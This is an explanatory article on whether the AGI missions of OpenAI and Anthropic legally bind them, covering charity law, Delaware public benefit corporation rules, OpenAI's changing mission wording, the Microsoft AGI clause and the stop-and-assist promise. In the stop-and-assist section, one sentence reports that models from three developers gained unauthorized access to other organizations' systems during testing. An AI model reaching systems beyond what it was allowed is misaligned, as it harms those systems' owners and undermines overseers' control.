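# AGI Mission Statements as Binding Obligations on AI Companies

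## How a company's mission can become a legal duty

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say their purpose is to benefit humanity. The mission of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, benefit everyone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit in its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Both companies also sell products, compete for customers and spend investors' money.

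Decisions that serve a company's mission often also serve its revenue. When the two conflict, anyone who wants to hold the company to its mission needs standing, which is the legal right to bring the claim, and a rule that a judge can apply to the directors' conduct. Whether those exist depends more on where the company wrote its mission than on how the mission is worded.

### Where a company can write its mission

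A mission has the least legal force when it is only a slogan. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil," in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the words had no legal force, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. US securities law punishes false statements of fact in a prospectus, but courts usually treat broad aspirations as puffery, meaning statements too vague for an investor to rely on. The main consequence of dropping a slogan is damage to the company's reputation.

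A published policy is more specific, so outsiders can at least check whether the company follows it. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, is one example. Regulators can sometimes act when a company breaks its policy. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has for years brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy promises. But a company can normally rewrite its policy without anyone's permission. Because deception law punishes conduct that doesn't match a company's words, the company can avoid future violations by changing the policy to match its conduct.

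When a company makes a promise about its mission in a contract, it cannot change that promise alone. An investor or donor who bargained for the promise can sue if the company breaks it. But outsiders generally have no claim unless the parties meant to give them one, and the parties can agree to amend or waive the promise. A court also needs definite terms to enforce, and a shared hope about the future of AI may be too vague.

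The last place is the purpose clause, the part of a company's certificate of incorporation that states what the corporation is for. (A company must file this certificate with a state in order to exist.) Most business corporations use a stock phrase that permits any lawful activity and so adds no restriction. Their directors then work under the ordinary rule of Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate. The Delaware judge Nathan Cook (2026) restated that rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, under which directors must seek long-term value for stockholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. This leaves directors a good deal of room, since they can defend spending on safety as good for the business in the long run, but they cannot defend it as a sacrifice of stockholder value.

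A company's mission is legally binding in its own right only if the purpose clause states it and some body of law attaches a duty to that clause. The two legal forms that matter for AI companies are the charity and the public benefit corporation.

### How the law binds a charity to its purpose

A US charity is typically a nonprofit corporation with a charitable purpose clause and no owners. Its directors owe fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty and care) to the charitable purpose as well as to the corporation. Nobody receives the profits, and if the charity closes, its remaining assets must go to other charitable uses.

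Suppose a charity exists to run a free clinic, and a developer offers a large sum for its building. The directors may sell if the sale serves the clinic's patients, but they must still use the money for the clinic's purpose. They cannot divide it among themselves, or simply amend the purpose clause and open an art gallery with money that donors gave for medicine. If the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can redirect the assets to a similar one.

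A charity may own a profit-making company, as the OpenAI Foundation does. The charitable duty then falls on the charity's directors, who exercise its rights as owner. The company has its own board, whose duties come from the company's legal form.

Enforcing a charity's mission is awkward because a charity has no shareholders, who police a business because their own money is at stake. Its beneficiaries may be all the sick people in a city or, for a charity devoted to AGI, everyone alive, and no single beneficiary has a claim distinct from anyone else's. If all of them could sue, the charity might spend its funds on lawyers. US law therefore gives the job of enforcement to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who acts for the public. Ordinary members of the public mostly cannot sue, but some insiders can. California, for example, allows a charity's directors and officers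 to sue over misuse of its assets, and the state's attorney general can authorize a private person to bring a case.

An attorney general can investigate, go to court to remove directors or recover assets, and oppose a reorganization that would strip the charity of its assets. These powers are strong but discretionary. An office with only a few charity lawyers has to choose its cases, and it may prefer negotiated terms to a trial. Courts usually will not hear a complaint from a citizen who thinks those terms are too lenient.

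### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A second form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), which Delaware first authorized in 2013, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC is a for-profit company that has shareholders and can pay dividends and list its stock. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, which has run OpenAI's business since October 2025 under the OpenAI Foundation's control.

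The rules come from the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. This can be almost any "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Under section 365(a), the directors must then run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

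The subchapter requires directors to balance the three interests, but it does not weight or rank them or set a minimum for the public benefit. Section 365(b) also protects directors who balance them badly. It treats a director as having met the duty if the director was disinterested and the decision was informed and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

Suppose a PBC's stated benefit is safe AI, and its testers ask for a six-month delay to a new model that would lose the company $5 billion in sales. The directors read the testers' report, hear from the finance team, consider the people whom a faulty model might hurt, and vote to release. They have very probably met their duty, and they would also have met it by voting to wait. Unlike an ordinary corporate board, a PBC board may put its mission ahead of profit without fear of its shareholders, but the same protection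 covers a board that puts profit first.

Owning stock does not by itself disqualify a director from this protection, unless it would create a conflict of interest in an ordinary corporation too. A founder with a large fortune in the company's shares can therefore still count as disinterested when safety and revenue conflict. Delaware companies can also excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under Section 365(c), failing to meet the balancing requirement counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the company writes a stricter rule into its certificate.

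The freedom to favor the mission matters most when someone tries to buy the company. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control of it must seek the best price reasonably available. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, they would have had to accept an offer so far above their advisers' valuation. A PBC's board could have weighed the public interest and refused.

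People outside the company have much less power to enforce the mission. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the stated benefit, even if the benefit is meant for all of humanity. Someone injured by a product can still sue under ordinary injury law, but cannot sue the directors for neglecting the mission. The subchapter also gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balance.

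The law does require a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses the standards and makes the assessment itself. The company need not publish the statement or hire an outside assessor unless its certificate or bylaws require it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) advises boards to treat the report as a legal obligation and not as marketing. This is sound advice, but a board that picked easy standards and met them would still have complied.

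### Who may sue, in numbers

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake, individually or together.

To sue, plaintiffs must own at least 2% of an unlisted company's outstanding shares. Investors valued OpenAI Group at $500 billion in October 2025, so a 2% stake would be worth $10 billion if all shares are worth the same. Only a few large holders could reach that, and most large holders bought their stock to make money.

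If the company is listed on a national exchange, plaintiffs need only 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower threshold is $2 million, which is one five-thousandth of the $10 billion in the OpenAI example. Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq and sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, plaintiffs would need about 24,100 shares, which a small investment fund or a group of employees could hold. The number changes with the share price, because the shares are valued on the day the plaintiffs file.

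A large enough stake does not always let a shareholder sue. In a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the corporation's behalf, the plaintiff must normally have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so an activist cannot read about a reckless product launch and then buy shares to sue over it. Any money recovered goes to the corporation, and a suit to enforce the mission may ask a judge to make the company earn less, so few investors will pay lawyers to bring one.

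### What has happened in court

As of August 2026, no Delaware court appears to have held a PBC or its directors liable for neglecting a stated benefit. Simmerman and colleagues found no case law directly addressing PBCs before *Drakes Landing*, which Cook dismissed on July 29, 2026.

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, needed at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to satisfy its lenders. The day before the deadline, two investment funds that already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its stock offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert their debt into shares at a price far below that of the last funding round, which would raise their ownership to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers, and approved the deal in March. Holders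 of more than half the stock had written to object and ask for a vote, but they never got one.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued, so a 2% minimum would not have stopped them. They complained that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance three interests. The judge left open whether courts should still look more closely than usual when control of a PBC changes, and turned to the protection in section 365(b). The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they would have had to allege failures on all three interests, but they had addressed only price. Cook equated the "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" test with corporate waste, which in practice requires that the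 company got nothing for what it gave, and MPower had received its loan.

*Drakes Landing* is weak evidence about enforcing missions, because the plaintiffs didn't try to enforce one. Morrison Foerster noted that the complaint contained the phrase "public benefit" only once, to describe MPower's legal form, and nothing about the benefit MPower had promised. A plaintiff with internal documents showing that a board never discussed its stated benefit would have a stronger case. Shareholders can ask for such records before suing, and Cook faulted these plaintiffs for not doing so.

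Even so, the reasoning will make such a case hard to win. If only waste fails the last test, almost any release of a profitable product passes it. Morrison Foerster also thinks the opinion may offer a defense to directors who can show that they considered just one of the three interests. That would leave the duty with little force, since every board considers profit, but a later court could avoid this result by limiting Cook's remark to complaints that are only about price. The protection can also extend to outsiders, such as an investor who pressed a board to set its mission aside. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) points out that once the law treats directors as having met their duties, a claim that someone else helped them breach those duties also fails.

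The empty record probably reflects the high bar to suing an unlisted company, the weak incentive to sue a listed one, and the small number of PBCs that have ever listed, though it could instead mean that PBCs keep their promises. Ortutay's examples of listed PBCs were the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

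### Changing the mission, and guarding it

A duty created by a public benefit clause lasts only as long as the clause does. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required an ordinary corporation to get approval from two-thirds of its voting stock before adopting such a clause. The current subchapter has no special vote for adopting or deleting one. Under general corporate law, the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the voting stock approves it, unless the company's certificate requires more. Shareholders who control a majority of the votes can thus change the mission of a public benefit corporation (PBC) with the board's agreement. A charity has less freedom. Section 363 even bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, which prevents one quick way of turning charitable assets into a business.

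The PBC form has no outside enforcer, so a company that wants one must create it by giving a body with no financial stake the power to overrule investors. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counted only three companies that had ever done this, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) examined OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI and proposed that corporate law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board, rather than leaving companies to design their own restraints. This requirement would apply regardless of what a company had promised.

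### Five questions for each company

Companies mix these devices, and a mission can be strong on paper in one respect and empty in another. The same five questions apply to each case:

1. Where is the mission written? A company may put its most ambitious words in a policy and much looser ones in its certificate of incorporation.
2. Who owes a duty to it? It may be the directors of a charity, the directors of a PBC, a party to a contract, or nobody.
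3. Who can enforce it? The person needs standing, and also the information and the motive to act.
4. Who can change it? If the people whom the mission restrains can rewrite it on their own, it restrains them only until they decide otherwise.
5. What decision has it altered? Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. A safety measure that also pleases customers proves little. The telling cases are those in which a company gave up money, speed or control that it would otherwise have kept, and in which the record ties that choice to the mission and not to a regulator, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

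## OpenAI's mission wording and its definition of AGI

OpenAI has described its mission in certificates of incorporation, tax returns, a published Charter, an investment contract and letters to regulators. The wording varies a lot, and some of the versions critics quote most often have little legal force.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit called OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation. It attached a copy of its first certificate of incorporation to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's attorney general. Under the certificate's purpose clause, the corporation was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source" it "when applicable," meaning release it for anyone to use and modify.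 The clause does not mention AGI or safety. Another article irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to these purposes and bars any private person from taking its income or assets.

On the form itself, OpenAI described a grander goal of advancing digital intelligence for the good of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," and helping the world build "safe AI technology." A charity must describe itself truthfully on such a form, but the description does not set its purpose. A director who ignored the description would have breached a duty only if the same conduct also violated the purpose clause.

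The familiar wording of OpenAI's mission comes from its April 2018 Charter, where the company wrote that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and defined AGI in the same sentence. It also wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." But a company can't create an enforceable duty to everyone alive by publishing a statement of principles.

Two years later, in April 2020, OpenAI moved the mission into a binding document, its amended certificate, which gives the nonprofit's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." The clause omits the Charter's definition of AGI and drops the commitment to open source. Legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees relied on it in *OpenAI's Proposed Corporate Restructuring* (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

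In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations called that change an illegal diversion of charitable assets. They argued that OpenAI could not use money given under the old purpose, or products built with it, for the new one. They accepted that there are reasons to worry about open-source AI, but thought OpenAI had acted to benefit its investors. The legal principle is sound, but the facts support the petitioners less well because OpenAI had promised only to "seek to" open source its technology "when applicable." It could probably have kept its models closed without amending anything.

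Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, the directors were the corporation's only members, and the members elected the directors and voted on changes to the certificate of incorporation. The directors could therefore rewrite the purpose clause that bound them, subject to outside checks from charity law and the attorneys general.

OpenAI also wrote its mission into a contract. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set terms for people who held interests in its business through a company called Aestas. It opens with a notice that the company exists to ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity," and that the duty to this mission and to the Charter's principles will "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." This gave safety and the Charter some contractual force, mainly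 as a defense for OpenAI. Investors who had accepted these terms would struggle to complain if OpenAI put the mission ahead of their returns, but the notice gave the public no right to insist that it do so.

When OpenAI Group became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general required it to have the same mission as the Foundation. The mission is now in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, which gives the Charter more standing than an ordinary web page. But the certificate does not include the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to help a suitable rival that comes close to AGI first. *Statement on OpenAI's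 Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, concluded that the clause would bind the company only if it were in the certificate.

| Document | Stated purpose | Mention of safety | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's certificate, 2015 | Fund AI research, development and distribution | None | Bound the directors until OpenAI amended it |
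| Tax filings for 2016–2020 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity | "safe AI technology" | Information for the tax authority |
| Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | "safe and beneficial AGI" | A policy, which OpenAI Group has had to publish since 2025 |
| Nonprofit's certificate, 2020 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None in the mission itself | Binds the Foundation's directors |
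| Tax filings for 2021–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "safe AI technology," with "safely" added for 2022 and 2023 | Information for the tax authority |
| Aestas agreement, 2023 | Ensure that safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity | "safe" | A contract with holders of interests in the business |
| OpenAI Group's certificate, 2025 | Same as the Foundation's | None in the mission itself | Directors must balance it with other interests, except on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission |
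| Tax filing for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | Information for the tax authority |

### The loss of "safely"

US charities file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service that includes a brief description of their mission or main activities. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison compares OpenAI's nine returns for 2016 to 2024. He reports that the first cut came in the return for 2018, when OpenAI removed its plan to build AI as part of a larger community and share its work openly. In 2021 it replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and changed its role from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely," so that the aim became AI that "safely benefits humanity." In the return for 2024, it deleted nearly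 everything, leaving a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the deletion after OpenAI released that return in November 2025. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, he connected it with the company's shift toward profit. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes his sharper criticism that the changes are an explicit signal that OpenAI ranks profit above the safety of its products. Ebrahim also warned that without safety in either entity's mission, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." Gioino also quotes OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach had "changed to serve the same goal."

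Gioino reports that "safely" was in every return before the one for 2024, but her own year-by-year list has it only in those for 2022 and 2023. The returns before 2022 all referred to "safe AI technology," so the return for 2024 was the first not to mention safety.

Deleting "safely" changed little in law. Willison points out that the mission field on the tax return has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. But the directors' duty comes from the purpose clause in OpenAI's certificate, and the mission in that clause never included "safely." The 2015 version didn't mention safety. The 2020 version has a secondary sentence that allows, but doesn't require, OpenAI to support efforts to distribute the technology safely. For three years, OpenAI had told the IRS that its mission was to build AI, while its certificate gave a different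 mission. The return for 2024 matched the certificate.

Ebrahim's point about accountability therefore applies better to the certificate than to the tax return. Directors could reasonably argue that AGI cannot benefit all of humanity unless it is safe, and a court might well agree, but it would have to infer that from the word "benefits." The restructuring agreements partly addressed this by adding separate safety duties. The same edit to the tax return also removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," and that deletion is stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities. The phrase had been in every return since 2016 and dealt directly with conflict between the mission and money.

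### What the Charter definition leaves open

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The company repeated this definition in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) quotes a looser version of the mission, in which AGI means systems "generally smarter than humans," with no reference to work. OpenAI's memorandum with California uses the term AGI several times but never defines it.

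The Charter definition sounds measurable, but each part of it leaves a choice to whoever applies it.

The Charter does not specify how long a system must work without help, or how much checking it may need, to count as "highly autonomous." It is also unclear whether autonomy refers to what a system could do or to how people use it. Suppose a system can run a company's accounts alone for a month, but the company has an accountant approve every payment. The system is highly autonomous if judged by its ability, but not if judged by its use. If use is the test, a developer that kept people in charge for safety's sake could say indefinitely that it had not built AGI.

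"Outperform humans" is a stricter test than the ordinary idea of AGI as AI able to do most of what people can do, because equaling people is not enough. But the comparison could be with an average worker, a specialist or the best team in the world, and it could concern quality, speed or cost. A system that translates a contract slightly worse than a professional, but in a few seconds and for a few cents, outperforms the professional on speed and cost but not on quality.

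The "most" in "most economically valuable work" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear what is being counted. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, forty have desk jobs that pay $100,000 a year, and sixty do physical work, such as building or nursing, for $40,000. Every job consists of 20 tasks. A new AI system beats people at 18 of the tasks in each desk job, but at only 5, mostly paperwork and scheduling, in each physical job.

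| What counts as work | The system's share | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, equally weighted | 1,020 of 2,000 (51%) | Yes |
| Jobs in which it beats people at most tasks | 40 of 100 (40%) | No |
| Wages paid for those jobs | $4.0 million of $6.4 million (62.5%) | Yes |
| Jobs in which it beats people at every task | 0 of 100 (0%) | No |
| Desk jobs in which it beats people at most tasks | 40 of 40 (100%) | Yes |

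The Charter makes no exception for physical work, so its definition of AGI, read literally, includes such work. A system without capable robots might then fail to meet the definition, however well it did desk work. A developer could still argue that the definition was only ever meant to cover intellectual work. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, is hard to place under any of these measures.

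Wages create another problem because the technology affects them. If competition from the system pushed pay for desk jobs down to $30,000, those jobs would account for only a third of all wages. The system would then no longer count as AGI by that measure, even though it hadn't changed.

The looseness of OpenAI's definition of AGI matters less for a statement of general aims than for a promise that takes effect when AGI is reached. People can work toward safe AI without agreeing on when AGI arrives. But a board that wanted to delay or hasten a finding of AGI could choose the measure that suited it, and an outsider would have trouble showing that the choice was wrong.

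### Whether OpenAI has to build AGI itself

The binding mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome." On this reading, OpenAI could fulfill its mission even if a rival used its published safety research to build a better system and took the market, an outcome that an ordinary company would consider a failure.

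OpenAI does not always word its mission the same way. In its 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it first described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, later referred to its "mission of developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity," and then said the mission was "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity." The wording matters because raising capital and selling products serve a mission to develop AGI almost by definition, but serve a mission to ensure a good outcome only when they make that outcome more likely. Under the second kind of mission, the directors have to ask whether these activities do so.

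OpenAI has a serious argument for staying in front. Its Charter says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In the letter, OpenAI argued that without more money it would fall behind companies that have no charitable mission, and that a few powerful people might then control AGI. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, made a related point in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that the more the business succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy. These arguments may be right in a particular case, but accepting them as a general rule would make nearly every profitable decision a service to the mission, and the mission could then never count against one.

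### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

The definition of AGI had financial consequences for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the AGI clause back to July 2019, when Microsoft first invested and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power.

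Accounts differ slightly on how achieving AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights. Willison describes a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, while Not For Private Gain describes an exclusion that covered only AGI technology. Under both accounts, Microsoft could have lost access to the most valuable technology its money had helped create. According to AI Productivity, OpenAI's board decided whether AGI had been achieved, so OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had met a standard nobody had defined precisely.

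This exclusion also supported the mission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Not For Private Gain observed that OpenAI could therefore have chosen not to commercialize AGI at all if that served humanity best.

Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI and good reason to want a firmer definition of AGI than the Charter's. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

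This made sense as a contract term because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had the means to pay its early investors in full. It was an odd definition of AGI, since a mediocre chatbot could meet it by selling enough advertising, while a system that outperformed every scientist could fail it by earning too little. The test was also not fully objective, because the companies could disagree about whether a system was *able* to generate profits it had not yet earned. OpenAI now had one definition of AGI for the public and another for its investors, and Microsoft's rights depended on the investors' version.

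The companies changed the terms again in October 2025, as part of the restructuring. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Fortune reported that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that the panel verified as AGI. OpenAI could therefore no longer withhold AGI from Microsoft by declaring that it had been achieved. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Not For Private Gain argued that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI, apart from its powers over safety decisions and the appointment of directors.

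In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, they amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that its license to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." That percentage is 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

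Willison concluded from those words that the AGI clause was dead. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, concluded the same, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the clause was gone. They are right about the license and the revenue share, which now depend on dates and a cap. But Microsoft did not mention the expert panel or its access to OpenAI's research methods in the April announcement. If the October 2025 term on research survived, a finding of AGI before 2030 would still end that access. The published terms show no other effect of AGI on the agreement.

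Over seven years, the companies replaced an open-ended term with a profit figure, then a panel, and finally fixed dates. They could do this because each had money at stake and could refuse to sign. The public, for whose benefit the mission exists, had no comparable role in the negotiations. The certificates still depend on a term that the Charter defines only loosely, and nobody is assigned to decide whether AGI has arrived or whether it benefits all of humanity. The directors make the first judgment, and an attorney general who disagreed would have to persuade a court without an agreed test.

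A precise test for AGI would have its own dangers, as the $100 billion figure showed. Charities also work under broad purposes, such as advancing education, without anyone having to certify when they have achieved them. Directors could apply the mission to most of OpenAI's decisions without knowing exactly what counts as AGI. The stop-and-assist clause is harder to apply without a precise definition, because it takes effect only when another project comes close to building AGI.

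## OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets close to AGI "before we do," then "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements," and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

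OpenAI said in the same passage that it made the promise because it feared a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." Two companies might each want six more months to test a powerful model but not take them, because each expects the other to use the delay to get ahead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) calls this a race to the bottom. If one company withdraws and lends its staff and computers to the other, the remaining company can take the extra time without falling behind.

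The promise cost OpenAI little in 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory with no product to sell. Keeping it now would be very expensive. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026 (Not For Private Gain, 2026). *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) says such a promise could require a company to "effectively shut down or fundamentally change" its business. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is supposed to put the mission first, would also lose heavily because it owns a stake in OpenAI Group worth close to $200 billion.

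### What the clause leaves open

OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether a rival qualifies. The decision therefore falls to its own executives and directors, who might give up their company by saying yes. They would also have to decide on poor evidence, because developers usually keep their most advanced models secret and a rival that expects to win has little reason to show OpenAI how close it is to AGI.

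The Charter does not specify whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. A rival could want AGI to benefit everyone and still disagree with OpenAI about military contracts or about releasing models for anyone to modify. "Safety-conscious" is easier to check, since OpenAI could look at a rival's safety policies, test results and accidents. But the Charter sets no minimum, and it is unclear whether the rival must meet a fixed standard or only be as careful as OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. Perhaps none of the three would meet a strict fixed standard. Anthropic and Meta would look better when compared with OpenAI, whose incident Not For Private Gain considered arguably the most serious.

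The rival must also be close to AGI, which the Charter defines only loosely. "Success" in the suggested trigger is also ambiguous, because it could mean building AGI or building it safely. A hasty developer might have a 60% chance of building AGI but only a 30% chance of building it safely.

OpenAI could "stop competing" by pausing work on its most advanced models while still selling ChatGPT, or by closing the business. Its help might be limited to safety research, or it might include engineers, data centers and the models themselves. The Charter leaves these terms to an agreement with the rival, which may not want one. A company about to build AGI might see a competitor's engineers as a security risk. Because so many essential terms are missing, a US court would be unlikely to enforce the promise as a contract, even if someone had standing to sue.

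### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI's directors accept that a rival is careful and well-intentioned. They estimate that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and that OpenAI has a 70% chance. The rival's better-than-even chance suggests that the promise applies, but the rival must also come close "before we do," and OpenAI looks closer.

This estimate of who would finish first assumes that the two companies' chances are independent and that, if both succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. Both succeed in 42% of cases (0.6 × 0.7), only the rival in 18%, and only OpenAI in 28%. Splitting the 42% evenly gives the rival a 39% chance of finishing first and OpenAI a 49% chance. The table below keeps the rival's chance at 60% and changes only OpenAI's estimate of its own chance.

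| OpenAI's estimate of its own chance | Rival is first | OpenAI is first | Neither succeeds within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| 40% | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| 20% | 54% | 14% | 32% |

If "before we do" means that the rival is more likely than OpenAI to finish first, the promise applies when OpenAI rates its own chance at 40%, but not at 70%. If it means that the rival will probably finish first, the promise applies only when OpenAI rates its own chance below one in three. The rival is equally close to AGI in each case. Only OpenAI's estimate of its own chance differs, and a company raising money and recruiting researchers has good reasons to keep that estimate high.

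This problem does not arise if "before we do" means only that OpenAI has not yet built AGI. A rival's 60% chance would then be enough, whatever OpenAI thought of its own prospects. The suggested trigger supports this reading because it mentions only the rival's chance. OpenAI's stated reason for the promise does too, since two companies with chances of 60% and 70% are in the kind of close race it feared. But the leader would then have to stop competing and help a company that was behind it. OpenAI would probably object that nobody makes a promise like that, and the ordinary sense of "before we do" supports that objection.

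### Whether the clause binds OpenAI

Before the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's contract with investors put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, which would have helped the company defend a decision to stop competing. The Charter's legal force now depends mainly on the restructuring agreements.

Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." On a narrow reading, OpenAI Group only has to publish the document. The rest of the sentence identifies the document, in words close to the Charter's opening line. The memorandum also excludes any understanding outside its text. On this reading, OpenAI could comply by keeping the Charter online, regardless of what it did when a rival came close to AGI.

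On a broader reading, OpenAI Group must also act on the principles. The
words "will use" refer to future conduct, and the memorandum includes the statement among the representations that the attorney general understood OpenAI would implement. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described the term more strongly. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office secured a commitment that would include OpenAI Group "using the principles" in the Charter to execute the mission. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in that office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got," a description that would hardly fit a duty only to keep the Charter online.

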